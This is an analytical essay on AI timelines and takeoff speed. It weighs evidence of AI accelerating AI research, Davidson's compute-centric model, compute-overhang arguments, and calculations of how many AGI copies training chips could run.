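*When AI Builds AI*, by Newman, Khan and colleagues, describes a July 2025 workshop where experts disagreed about what the growing use of AI in research meant. Some saw it as a sign that full automation and a rapid acceleration were coming, while others saw it as an ordinary extension of existing software tools.

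Public tests of AI's abilities don't show how much AI is speeding up AI development. On CORE-Bench, which asks an AI to reproduce the results of published papers by rerunning their code, the best systems went from about 20% in 2024 to nearly perfect scores fifteen months later. But Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which describes that result, acknowledges that such tests can't measure this speedup. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) likewise warn that test scores may not reflect how much research AI has automated. Finding out requires evidence from inside AI companies.

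In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August (Campbell, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, 2026), up from below 1% in February. The estimate is one of three measurements in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, along with how well people oversee AI agents and how the company divides its compute.

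If Claude had done 26% of the work at little cost and the company's researchers had divided the rest among themselves, research would have gone about 35% faster. Five years at that pace would bring AGI forward by a little under two years. But Claude led that work under human supervision and didn't do all of it, and Anthropic used ratings from its own models to decide who had led what. The work Claude led might have mattered less than the rest, or Claude might have helped a great deal with work that people led. The rise in Claude's share since February is more informative than the share itself, because it suggests that AI's role was growing quickly.

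Anthropic has also tested whether Claude could choose a better next step than the human had at difficult moments in real research projects. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude's score rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026. Choosing what to try next is a large part of research, and AI that could only write code would leave those choices to people.

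The Next Web also reports that the length of task AI can reliably complete alone had been doubling roughly every four months, compared with every seven months previously. We would expect this if AI were speeding up AI research. But companies were also spending more on compute during this time, and we can't tell from the change in pace how much each contributed.

A month after Anthropic's estimate, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) reached a more sceptical conclusion. It found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, although AI was automating some parts of the work with people still involved.

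Both findings can be true. If writing code takes a fifth of a project's time, even instant coding leaves the other four fifths unchanged. Researchers may spend much of that remaining time waiting for experiments to run. Until AI speeds up the slowest steps too, a company can automate a lot of work without making much faster progress.

In an interview published on 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, as a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) explains that AI was helping researchers to design systems, tune their settings, generate training data and find errors. Kavukcuoglu credited this with faster releases as well as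 better models, but he did not claim that the process ran by itself. Google had released four versions of Gemini 4 between 13 October and 18 November.

The October report is better evidence of the size of the speed-up, because it was meant to measure the whole research process. Four releases in five weeks might reflect faster research, but a lab can also release several versions of the same advance. Still, the report and the last of these releases were at most six weeks apart, and the situation may have been changing. Kavukcuoglu's remarks are a reason to doubt that the October finding will hold for long.

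The evidence supports the claim that AI weaker than AGI can do real AI research. It leaves open whether AI was speeding up research by a few percent or by a third in 2026, which greatly affects how many years a gradual takeoff would save.

If AI is already speeding up research notably, the argument applies differently to forecasts made now. The speedup began on a date that is the same in every future we might compare, so a longer path from there to AGI just means a later AGI, as the commenter who fixed the date of weaker AI argued. The original argument still applies to stronger help that hasn't arrived. For an AGI of given difficulty, AI that doubles the pace of research would bring AGI sooner if it came in 2027 than if it came in 2029. But much of the remaining uncertainty is about how much research AGI still needs.

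## Why easier AGI would come both sooner and faster

Suppose two people agree about how much early AI will help researchers but disagree about how hard AGI is to build. The one who thinks AGI is easier will expect it sooner. That person should usually also expect a faster takeoff, because if AGI is easy to build, it can't be enormously harder than the useful AI that comes before it.

The same reasoning applies to one person who is unsure how hard AGI is to build. If they learned that AGI was coming soon, they would have evidence that it was easy, and therefore that takeoff would be fast.

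### A ceiling on the difficulty gap

Takeoff here means the period from AI that can readily do 20% of cognitive tasks to AGI, and the difficulty gap is how much more effective compute AGI takes than that 20% level. If the AI that developers have trained so far falls short of the 20% level, reaching it must take more effective compute than they have used. The whole gap must then lie between the effective compute used so far and the amount AGI requires, so the easier AGI is, the smaller the gap can be.

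In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson (2023) judged that even 10<sup>27</sup> calculations with 2020 algorithms, about 300 times as many as the best AI of the time took, would not be enough for the 20% level. If AGI takes 10<sup>36</sup> calculations, as he guessed, the gap between that level and AGI must be smaller than a factor of 10<sup>9</sup>. If AGI takes only 10<sup>31</sup>, the gap must be smaller than 10<sup>4</sup>. His best guess for the gap was 10<sup>4</sup>, so he would have to lower it, and a narrower gap takes less time to cross.

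A simpler version of the limit depends only on how much time is left before AGI. If AI can't yet do 20% of cognitive tasks and AGI arrives in five years, going from 20% to AGI will take less than five years. If AGI arrives in thirty years, that step could take two years or twenty-five. Early AGI therefore rules out a slow takeoff, but late AGI could follow a slow or a fast one. This limit doesn't apply to the period from AGI to superintelligence, which could last for decades however soon AGI arrives.

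AGI difficulty and the size of the gap may also have a common cause. For some tasks, an AI in training needs to work for only about ten seconds before it can learn from the result. For others, such as running a research project, it might have to work for a month, which is about 260,000 times as long, so each lesson takes far more computing power. If training on short tasks is enough for the 20% level but AGI needs training on month-long ones, AGI would be hard to build and the gap would be wide, probably more than 10<sup>5</sup>. If short tasks are enough for AGI too, it would be easier to build and the gap would be narrower.

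Davidson also expected developers to cross the gap more quickly if AGI is easy. If AI reaches the 20% level soon, the largest training run will still use a small share of the world's chips, and companies can raise that share fast. If AI gets there late, companies may have already raised it, and engineers may be close to the limits of current chip technology.

The ceiling also implies that someone with strong evidence of a wide gap should conclude that AGI is hard, and so expect it later. Davidson includes this argument in his best case for a slow takeoff, along with AI Impacts' finding that AI took decades to cross the range of human ability in chess, Go and draughts. If office work resembles those games, the gap is wide and people with short timelines are probably wrong. One possible reply is that spending on game-playing AI grew more slowly, and AI didn't speed up the research.

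### Davidson's odds for easy and hard AGI

Davidson's main odds for the length of takeoff rest on his median guess for AGI difficulty, 10<sup>36</sup> calculations. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, he also gave odds for a much easier AGI. Each number of calculations is the middle of a wide range:

| Length of takeoff (20% of cognitive tasks to 100%) | AGI takes about 10<sup>36</sup> calculations | AGI takes about 10<sup>31</sup> calculations |
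|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 25% | 40% |
| Under 3 years | 50% | 70% |
| Under 10 years | 80% | 90% |

Making AGI 100,000 times easier lowers his estimated chance of a takeoff longer than ten years from 20% to 10%. The two forecasts still overlap a great deal. Even with the easier AGI, he gave a takeoff of more than three years a 30% chance.

Davidson based these odds on thousands of simulations, which he then adjusted for things his model left out, such as sudden jumps and delays in putting AI to use. In the simulations, the easier AGI brought the median date of full automation forward from 2043 to about 2034 and cut the median takeoff from 2.9 years to 1.7. The longest takeoffs shrank most. The slowest tenth took more than 12.5 years with the harder AGI, but more than 6.1 years with the easier one. When he counted only tasks in AI software and hardware research, the median fell only from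 4.3 years to 3.7, and the fastest tenth of takeoffs became no faster. A ceiling would produce roughly this pattern, since it would remove long takeoffs and have little effect on short ones.

Davidson built part of this link into the model. Each simulation drew values for AGI difficulty and the gap, and he correlated them so that high difficulty tended to come with a wide gap. He also had the model redraw any combination implying that 2023 AI could already do more than 1% of the economy's tasks or 5% of AI research. This enforced the ceiling and lowered the median gap from 10,000 to about 2,000. Davidson thinks he probably made the correlations between his inputs too strong. Because the link is partly built in, the simulations show how large the effect could be if his reasoning is right, but they are not independent evidence for it.

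To get a takeoff longer than ten years from his model, Davidson generally had to assume that AGI would take at least 10<sup>38</sup> calculations, a hundred times his best guess. If AI well short of AGI will be worth tens of trillions of dollars a year, and AGI isn't extremely hard to develop, he finds it difficult to believe that decades will separate the two. AI that valuable would attract huge investment and speed up research, so developers would then reach AGI within about ten years.

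Progress since 2023 suggests that useful AI, at least, was easier to build than Davidson guessed. He estimated that the largest training run at the time used about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> calculations. With tenfold growth a year, effective compute would have reached roughly 5 × 10<sup>27</sup> by August 2026. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research that month. If AGI takes 10<sup>36</sup> calculations, then by Davidson's formula, AI that can do even 5% of all cognitive tasks would need about 4 × 10<sup>30</sup>. Part of the gap may exist because AI research is easier to automate than most work, as Davidson expected.

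However, early success with useful AI has two possible explanations, with opposite implications for takeoff speed. If every level of ability is easier to reach than Davidson thought, AGI will come sooner and takeoff will be faster. If only the lower levels are easier, the difficulty gap is wider than he thought, and takeoff will be slower. To tell which is right, we would need to know how hard the last tasks are, and we can infer little about that from AI's success at the first ones.

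### Why takeoff after a long wait might be slower

In *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, Forethought expects a similar pattern in a later period, after AI has fully automated AI research. It considers three dates for that milestone (the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045) and expects takeoff to be slower the later the date. It calls the note rough and is not very confident in its conclusions, but it gives two reasons.

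AGI may take a long time because each improvement in AI is difficult, expensive or slow. Suppose AI needs ten more improvements to automate AI research and another ten to become superintelligent. If each improvement takes human researchers a year, they automate AI research in ten years. An AI workforce that does twenty years of human research every year then reaches superintelligence in six months. If each improvement takes three times as much research, the first ten take thirty years and the next ten take eighteen months. The example assumes that improvements are about equally hard before and after AI research is automated, and that the AI workforce is the same size in both cases.

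Forethought's other reason comes from its earlier paper *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*. Better AI can lead to still better AI through three feedback loops, which run at different speeds:

- **Software.** AI finds better algorithms, which a lab can use almost at once. Even training a new model from scratch takes months, not years.
- **Chip design.** AI designs better chips, but manufacturers sometimes have to upgrade a factory before they can produce them.
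- **Chip production.** AI helps to build more chip factories and the machines inside them, which supply the chips to run more AI. This loop involves the most construction and is the slowest. Davidson expected world spending on AI chips to double only about every three years, even after investors had recognised AI's value, partly because factories take so long to build.

AI will probably automate the fast software loop first, because building factories also takes physical labour. If that loop is powerful enough by itself, takeoff can begin early and go quickly. If it isn't, takeoff has to wait until AI can also speed up chip design and production, and then goes only as fast as those processes allow. Forethought therefore expects better software to drive most of the progress in the 2027 scenario, and thinks later takeoffs are more likely to depend on chip production.

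Ajeya Cotra describes a slow takeoff in much the same way. In Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*, she compares a fast and a slow takeoff that both begin when AI automates the intellectual side of science in 2028. She adds in a footnote that she used the same date for both only for illustration, and that people who expect a slower takeoff should probably also expect this milestone later.

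The argument from feedback loops is weaker than it looks, because automating the slow loops doesn't slow down the fast one. If AI first takes over AI research in 2045, the software loop can start at full strength then, and any progress in chips would add to it. A late date is evidence of a slow takeoff only if it shows that the software loop is weak. If AI had been doing most AI research for fifteen years without much acceleration, the loop would probably be weak, since good new algorithms would presumably have become hard to find. But if AI had been poor at research until 2044, we could infer little from the long wait about what would happen once it became good.

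### How both arguments can be right

An invented example shows how all this fits with the argument that a gradual takeoff brings AGI earlier. AGI may be easy or hard to build, and at each level of difficulty the gap may be wide or narrow:

| | Wider gap | Narrower gap |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy AGI** | AGI in 7 years, after a 3-year takeoff | AGI in 10 years, after a 1-year takeoff |
| **Hard AGI** | AGI in 25 years, after a 12-year takeoff | AGI in 40 years, after a 5-year takeoff |

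Within each row, AGI arrives earlier when takeoff is slower. If researchers again complete one unit of research a year before the 20% level and 2.5 units a year afterwards, easy AGI takes 11.5 units whether the gap is wider (4 units before the 20% level and 7.5 after) or narrower (9 before and 2.5 after). Hard AGI takes about 50 units in both cases if useful AI raises the pace to 3.1 units a year.

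Between the rows, the pattern reverses. Easy AGI arrives sooner than hard AGI and has a shorter takeoff, whichever gap we choose.

Suppose a forecaster considers all four worlds equally likely. The expected takeoff is then a little over five years. If the forecaster learns that AGI will arrive within ten years, only the worlds with easy AGI remain, and the expected takeoff falls to two years. But if the forecaster already knows that AGI is hard, learning that it will arrive in 25 years rather than 40 raises the expected takeoff from eight and a half years to twelve.

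The result also depends on how much more research hard AGI takes than easy AGI. Suppose the difference were only 1.5 units, so that hard AGI arrived in 8.5 years after a 3-year takeoff or in 11.5 years after a 1-year takeoff. The two earliest arrivals would then both have slow takeoffs, so an early AGI would be evidence of a slow takeoff.

The answer therefore depends on whether a forecaster is more unsure about AGI difficulty or about the size of the gap at a given difficulty. Davidson was extremely unsure about difficulty. His simulations gave about a 10% chance of full automation before 2030 and at least a 10% chance that it would not come before 2100. When he varied his inputs one at a time, AGI difficulty affected the length of takeoff more than any other input, including the gap. A forecaster with similar uncertainty who learns that AGI is coming soon should consider a fast takeoff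 more likely than before.

This claim is about what we could infer from an early date, and it doesn't imply that everything that brings AGI forward also speeds up takeoff. If a company makes weak AI useful to researchers sooner, AGI arrives earlier but is no easier to build. In the table, that moves the world left along its row, towards a longer takeoff.

### Hard to build but quick at the end

Easy AGI rules out a very wide difficulty gap, but the gap can also be narrow when AGI is hard. Many jobs consist of interconnected tasks that depend on one person knowing the whole situation, and businesses typically need decades to reorganise work so that a machine can take over part of it. If AI is of little use until it can do almost the entire job, it will reach the 20% level only shortly before AGI, however hard AGI is.

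Evidence from human brains also suggests a narrow gap. People with brains 10% larger score about 5 IQ points higher on average. Davidson extrapolates this relationship far beyond the data and calculates that someone with a brain ten times as large would score about 120 points higher, which he thinks would be enough to get from the 20% level to AGI. For an AI, closing that gap might take 10 to 100 times as much effective compute, whether AGI takes 10<sup>31</sup> or 10<sup>36</sup> calculations. But the estimate treats intelligence as a single scale, so it doesn't account for how uneven AI's abilities are.

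If AGI is hard and the gap between useful AI and AGI is narrow, AGI will come late and takeoff will be fast. Davidson thinks this is the only case in which AGI probably won't arrive by 2060. With a wide gap, useful AI would arrive much earlier and speed up the remaining work, even if AGI were very hard. Later AGI may therefore not mean slower takeoff at the latest dates. AGI in 2045 may well come with a slower takeoff than AGI in 2030. But if AGI hasn't arrived by 2080, the most likely explanation is that useful AI was also very hard to build, and the step from useful AI to AGI could be short.

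Even if AGI is hard to build, a single discovery could still cause a large, sudden jump in AI capabilities. In 2023, Davidson estimated about a 6% chance of a jump worth more than ten years of progress around the human level. At those odds, the possibility of jumps only slightly weakens the link between hard AGI and slow takeoff, though people who expect one decisive idea would give it much more weight.

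However, AGI that is easier to train might take longer to become superintelligent. Davidson warns that if training AGI takes less than about 10<sup>28</sup> calculations, developers may not have enough computing power to run the number of copies needed to speed up research much. If training takes 10<sup>36</sup> calculations, which is his best guess, he estimates that the world could run about ten trillion AGIs by the time the first is trained.

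## The compute overhang argument that later AGI means a sharper jump

Davidson's figure of ten trillion AGIs depends on how much computing power the world will have when someone trains the first one. In an argument from 2010, this dependence links late AGI with a fast takeoff from AGI to superintelligence. The world adds computing power every year, so the longer AGI takes to arrive, the more chips there will be to run it. A compute overhang, or hardware overhang, is existing computing power that a new AI system or method could use at once.

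### A late idea and plentiful chips

Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg presented the argument in *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (2010). They begin with a forecast by several well-known AI researchers that cheap computers would exceed the processing power of the human brain within several decades, that people would write the software for human-level AI within another two decades, and that human-level AI would therefore probably exist before 2060.

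But researchers with fast computers still have to work out how to write the software. In a blog post the day after the talk, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), Sandberg noted that computing power had grown a billionfold since 1970, and the number of computer scientists twentyfold, without an equally radical improvement in machine intelligence. He suspected that progress depended on rare insights and on experiments that researchers have to do one after another. If so, 10,000 people working for one year probably can't match 1,000 people working for ten.

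Sandberg then compared two possibilities. If hardware holds AGI back, developers will build AGI as soon as they can afford to run it. It will take up most of their computers, so they can't run many more copies, and progress after AGI can go only as fast as they acquire more hardware. If software holds AGI back, computers will keep improving for years after they are good enough to run it. When someone works out the software, developers will have enough computing power to run many copies of the AGI, or very fast ones.

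Someone optimistic about software should therefore expect an early and fairly smooth takeoff, while a pessimist should expect a late and sharp one. Salamon (2011), who worked at the same institute as Shulman, repeated the point a few months later and added that most AI researchers at the time thought software was the bottleneck.

Nick Bostrom brought the idea to a wider audience in *Superintelligence* in 2014. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the book, he models the speed of takeoff as the effort going into improving an AI divided by how hard the AI is to improve. Hardware may be easy to scale up, because a project could simply buy many times more of it. Algorithms may also be easy to improve if only one last insight is missing.

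Put together, the argument has four premises:

1. The world's computing power keeps growing for as long as AGI is delayed.
2. AGI is delayed because an idea is missing, and there is already more than enough computing power to build and run it.
3. Once developers have the idea, they can put existing chips to work on AGI at once.
4. More chips allow more copies of the AGI, or faster ones, and these do research faster.

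If all four are true, then the later the idea comes, the less time AI will take to go from AGI to superintelligence.

Sandberg thought it was hard to argue coherently for a late but smooth takeoff. Forethought's attempt, which argues for a slow takeoff after a long wait, assumes that every improvement in AI takes a lot of research, both before and after AGI. Sandberg instead assumes that most of the difficulty ends once someone finds the missing idea.

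### Three meanings of "overhang"

People use the term "compute overhang" loosely. A 2023 forum post, *Taboo "compute overhang"*, recommends either defining it every time or avoiding it. Its author had asked some friends what it meant and got several different answers. Three meanings matter here, and waiting affects each kind of overhang differently.

The research group Epoch AI has estimated how many chips developers aren't yet using to train their best AI. In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), it found that the five AI developers with the most computing power probably used less than half of the world's total at the end of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20%.

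The other chips were already in use, for example to select posts for social media feeds or to run smaller companies' models. In *Is a compute crunch coming?*, Sevilla (2026) found that demand for AI output seemed to be growing much faster than the supply of chips to produce it. A leading lab that wanted the other chips would have to outbid their current users, so this kind of overhang depends on how far the lab can raise its spending.

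Waiting usually shrinks the compute overhang if developers are already training larger models every year. In an illustration from Epoch AI, two companies start with 20% of the world's AI computing power, and their computing power grows a third faster than the total, so they hold about 80% within five years. Waiting would enlarge the overhang only if developers saw little point in using more chips, as many did in 2010.

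The overhang can consist of **chips that can run many copies of an AI once developers have trained it**, which is closest to what Shulman and Sandberg had in mind. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018) defines the term as a situation where enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists by the time the software does. If the software comes first, while the hardware is still expensive, powerful AI stays rare for a while. Waiting can enlarge this overhang enormously or hardly at all, depending on what caused the wait.

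**Room to make the first AGI's algorithms more efficient.** The first AGI may use its chips wastefully, in which case better algorithms would get much more out of the same hardware. LessWrong's *Computing Overhang* calls this situation a computing overhang. In chess, for example, IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. But according to hippke's *Measuring hardware overhang*, the much later program Stockfish plays equally well on a desktop computer from 1994, three years before Deep Blue won.

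The later AGI arrives, the less room it has to improve the efficiency of methods that researchers already know about. Suppose the best possible algorithms are 10,000 times as efficient as today's. If researchers improve efficiency 2.5-fold a year, as they did in the decade that Davidson studied, algorithms will be about 98 times as efficient after five years. AGI could then improve them only about another hundredfold. But if AGI depends on an entirely new method, its first version may be just as inefficient in 2040 as it would have been in 2030.

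### How many copies a training run leaves room for

A short calculation gives the number of copies. A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The amount of computation per token depends on the model's number of parameters, which are the values that training adjusts. Let *P* be the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens.

- Running the model takes about 2*P* calculations per token.
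- Training it takes about 6*P* calculations per token, because the computer also has to work out how to adjust every parameter. The whole training run therefore takes 6*PD*.

Chips that finish the training in *T* seconds do 6*PD*/*T* calculations a second. If the developer then uses the same chips to run the model, they can produce

(6*PD* / *T*) ÷ 2*P* = 3*D* / *T* tokens per second.

The number of copies of a model that its training chips can run doesn't depend on the model's size. A model ten times as large takes ten times as many calculations to run, but training it in the same time also takes ten times as many chips.

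Suppose the developer trains on 30 trillion tokens for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. Three times 30 trillion, divided by 8.64 million, is about 10 million tokens a second, enough for a million copies that each produce ten tokens a second.

Ten tokens a second is close to the speed of human thought, which Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* puts at about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, or roughly eight a second. Since the copies could work around the clock, they would get through as many tokens in a day as almost four million people.

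However, AI often needs more tokens than a person to do the same work. Epoch AI reports that GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour. At that rate, the million copies would do the work of between 110,000 and 1.1 million people. The true number could be lower, because the formula assumes that chips calculate as quickly when they run a model as they did in training, but when running a model they often wait for data from memory.

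A separate estimate from actual hardware gives a similar result. *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* (2024), by the forum user devrandom, starts from a cluster of 24,000 chips, like the one Meta used to train a version of Llama 3. Each chip could run the model at about 2,000 tokens a second, so the cluster could run 1.2 million copies at 40 tokens a second each.

These numbers weaken one half of Sandberg's contrast, his expectation that an early AGI would fill its developers' computers and leave little room for copies. Training a modern AI takes vastly more computing power than running one copy of it, so even a developer that used every chip it could get to train AGI could run about a million copies as soon as training finished. *Isn't it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?*, a supplement to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes this point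 against people who want to build AGI quickly to avoid an overhang. It adds that an AI that needed much of the world's computing power just to run might still be clever enough to find far more efficient algorithms.

Epoch AI estimates that the leading AI labs employ around 10,000 people, not all of them researchers. AGI could therefore increase the research workforce at least tenfold, even if it arrived early and used tokens as heavily as GPT-5 sometimes does.

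A million copies may still be worth less than a million researchers. Commenters on devrandom's post pointed out that copies of one model would share the same blind spots, and that large organisations get more done than one person without being much more intelligent. But when one copy learns something useful, the developer can pass it on to all the others in an update, which no human organisation can do.

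### What five more years of chips would add

*New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Juniewicz and You, 2026) reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the world's whole stock of AI chips grows at that rate for five years, it will be about 98 times as large (2.5<sup>5</sup>). Whether the number of AGI copies also grows 98-fold depends on why AGI took five years longer.

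Suppose only an idea was missing, and training AGI takes no more computing power than it would have five years earlier. A developer with 98 times as many chips can then finish training in about one day instead of 100. In the formula, *T* is 98 times smaller, so the same chips can run 98 million copies.

Now suppose that AGI came later because training it always required 98 times as much computing power, and developers had to wait until they had enough chips. Training again takes 100 days. If AGI needs a larger model but no more data, *D* and *T* haven't changed, and the chips can run only a million copies.

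In practice, developers usually train larger models on more data. If the model and the data each grow about tenfold, the formula gives ten million copies. So waiting for computing power can also enlarge the overhang, though by much less than waiting for an idea.

| When AGI arrives | Why it took that long | Time to train | Copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | No extra wait | 100 days | 1 million |
| In five years | A missing idea | 1 day | 98 million |
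| In five years | Too few chips to train a larger model | 100 days | 1 million |
| In five years | Too few chips to train a larger model on more data | 100 days | 10 million |

A late date alone therefore doesn't imply a large overhang. We would also need to know whether developers could have trained AGI years earlier if they had known how. In 2026 they seem to want all the chips they can get, which suggests that more computing power still makes AI better. But even much larger versions of what they are building may not become AGI without another idea.

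Even in the missing-idea case, 98 times as many copies wouldn't necessarily make research 98 times as fast. If the speed of research rose only with the square root of the workforce, 98 million copies would work about ten times as fast as one million. That would still shorten a takeoff of two and a half years to three months.

### A weaker AI could use the chips first

The main objection is that AGI wouldn't be the first AI to use the surplus. Suppose someone finds the missing idea in 2040. The world had nearly as many chips in 2039, when developers presumably had a slightly worse algorithm or slightly less data. They could have used those chips to run a slightly weaker AI, and an even weaker one in 2038. If AI improves in small steps, it will use up the surplus gradually, and AGI will be only one more small step.

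Readers of Bostrom's book raised this objection in the comments on *Superintelligence 6*. One argued that if hardware is cheap and can partly make up for bad software, developers will already be using a lot of it before AI reaches human level. Bostrom also suggested that a new human-level AI could improve quickly by reading the internet, but the same reader doubted that it would have reached that level without already having read most of it.

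One reply is that if the right algorithm has little in common with earlier ones, it might not work at all until someone finds the last part of it. AI could then go from being nearly useless for research in 2039, however many chips it had, to being able to do all of it in 2040.

This reply answers the objection, but it makes the argument depend on an algorithmic breakthrough. As another reader noted in the same discussion, the overhang can't explain why AI would suddenly become able to use the extra chips. Someone who expects a sharp jump has to argue separately that such a breakthrough is likely. If one happens, the overhang makes the jump larger, because there are more chips to run the new algorithm.

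A sharp jump is possible even if the chips are already busy running weaker AI, because a company can replace one model with another on the same hardware in far less time than it takes to build a data centre. The size of the jump depends on how much better the new AI is at research than the old one. If the old AI was almost as good, replacing it adds little, but if it could only write code and the new one can also choose what to investigate, replacing a million copies could transform research within weeks.

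Davidson also argues that having plenty of computing power to run AI may make AGI arrive sooner, because developers can get more out of a weaker system by running it longer. For example, they can have it think about a problem for a long time, or try many approaches and keep the best.

Suppose an AI falls a little short of AGI, but can match human professionals if it uses 1,000 times as many tokens on every problem. Chips that could run a million copies at normal speed can then do the work of 1,000 professionals. Collectively, this is already AGI, but it arrives before anyone has trained a model that can do the same work without the extra tokens, and it provides a much smaller workforce than such a model would. In his forum post, devrandom lists this as a way the overhang might turn out smaller than he expects.

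Developers already make this trade to some extent. By Epoch AI's figures, an hour of human thought is equivalent to about 30,000 tokens, so GPT-5 used roughly 3 to 33 times as many tokens as a person on the same software tasks.

The more chips there are, the more of this developers can do, so a large surplus tends to bring AGI sooner and stop the surplus from growing further. But some problems may need an insight that a weaker AI would never reach, however long it ran. The smaller workforce may also grow. If the next model needs only ten times as many tokens as a person would, the same chips can do the work of 100,000 professionals instead of 1,000. The increase would then be spread over two generations of models, which could be only months apart.

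### Overhangs in other technologies

If overhangs are common, other technologies should sometimes have stalled while an important input kept improving, and then leapt ahead. In late 2023, AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* reported on a search through several hundred graphs of technological progress for cases in which an outside event, such as a war or a ban, had temporarily stopped progress. The search found no good example of overhang.

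The closest case was the land speed record. The Second World War stopped progress in 1939, and there was little more until 1963. Meanwhile, engineers developed jet engines for aircraft. After a jet-powered car first broke the record in 1963, there were two years of very rapid progress, but the record didn't quite get back to its earlier trend and soon stalled again. Few people were spending much on very fast cars, and with more money someone might have fitted a jet engine sooner.

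AI Impacts also considered alcohol in the United States, where Prohibition ended in 1933 after 13 years. Industry had improved a great deal by then, so an overhang might have made alcohol much cheaper. There are no good figures for its cost, but Americans drank less after Prohibition than before it, so there is no sign that the price fell suddenly. For nuclear power, AI Impacts looked at people's expectations. Supporters say that lighter regulation could bring construction costs back down to 1960s levels, but they don't expect costs to fall to where they would be if the improvements of the 1960s had continued.

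In the comments on *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies*, a forum copy of the study, one reader proposed the US Navy as an example. Treaties limited warship construction between the world wars while aircraft kept improving. The United States then went from seven large aircraft carriers at the start of the war to more than thirty by 1945. The study's author looked into it and found that the available figures for navies were too unreliable to settle the question. Another commenter argued that without the war, the United States would have built far fewer carriers, whether or not treaties had limited construction.

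Two cases that AI Impacts excluded may be the most relevant to Shulman and Sandberg's argument. The capacity of optical cables stalled until engineers could make three separate changes work together, which the next generation required. It then rose quickly, but only back to its earlier trend. Particle accelerators also went through slow periods that ended when physicists invented new designs. AI Impacts excluded these cases because the delays came from the technology itself and not from a policy, but a missing idea is that kind of delay. The cases show that progress can be fast after a missing idea arrives, but not that it is faster after a longer wait.

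The land speed record also differs from AI in who buys the underlying technology, which matters for the first premise. Builders of racing cars bought almost none of the world's jet engines, so the engines improved whether or not anyone was breaking records. But AI developers are among the main customers for the chips they use. If AI stopped improving for lack of an idea, investors would probably spend less on chips, and fewer chips would accumulate.

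Epoch AI estimates that AI chips provide about 30% more computing power per dollar each year. If annual spending on them levelled off after years in which the computing power sold had grown 2.5-fold a year, and no chips wore out, the world's stock of computing power would grow about eightfold in five years, instead of the 98-fold it would have grown at the earlier rate. By this rough calculation, an AGI delayed five years by a missing idea could start with about eight million copies.

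## How far compute can be scaled up once AGI arrives

The later AGI arrives, the more chips the world will have, but AI companies will also have had more time to buy them. A developer that uses only a small share of the world's chips when AGI arrives can quickly multiply its compute by renting or buying more, while one that already uses most of them has to wait for better chips and new factories.

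Spending headroom is how much further spending on AI, and AI's share of the world's chips, can rise when AGI arrives. Davidson writes in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* that using a larger fraction of the world's chips is central to takeoffs shorter than a year.

Headroom and the overhang from waiting affect different parts of a simple product:

a lab's compute = the world's compute × the lab's share of it

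Waiting raises the world's compute, while headroom limits how far the lab's share can rise.

Which effect is larger depends on why AGI came late. Suppose it came late because it needed a larger model, and so more chips to train it. As calculated earlier, the training chips can then run about a million copies whether AGI comes early or late. If the early lab trains on 5% of the world's chips and the late lab on 40%, the early lab could run 20 million copies on all the world's chips, and the late lab only 2.5 million. But if AGI came five years late because an idea was missing, the late lab could start with 98 million copies, far more than the early lab's maximum of 20 million.

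### What a larger share is worth

A lab that uses 5% of suitable chips could increase its compute at most 20-fold by taking over the rest (100 ÷ 5). A lab that uses 40% could increase it at most 2.5-fold (100 ÷ 40).

Taking over the other chips gives a lab growth that it would otherwise have to wait for. Juniewicz and You estimated that new computing capacity has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. If the world's total grows at the same rate, a lab with a constant share needs about 3.3 years to grow its compute 20-fold and one year to grow it 2.5-fold.

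A lab with AGI also cares about how many copies its chips can run, and this has been growing faster than their raw computing power. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. Running a model also depends on memory and on how fast chips can exchange data, and newer chips have improved at both. By this measure, the same gain in share is worth fewer years:

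| Lab's share of suitable chips | Largest possible increase | Years of growth at 2.5-fold a year | Years of growth at 4.6-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20-fold | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| 15% | 6.7-fold | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| 40% | 2.5-fold | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 80% | 1.25-fold | 0.2 | 0.1 |

No lab is likely to get every chip, so the increases in the table are upper limits. But the world keeps making chips while a lab expands. If the lab with 5% took a year to acquire the rest, and the world's total grew 2.5-fold in that year, the lab would end up with 50 times as much compute as it started with.

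### Moving chips that already exist

The quickest way for a lab to get more research compute is to serve fewer customers. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI split its compute about evenly in 2025 between research and development and serving users, so turning away every user would have roughly doubled its research compute. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, most of it on research and development and less than a third on serving customers. Dropping those customers would have increased Anthropic's research compute by roughly half.

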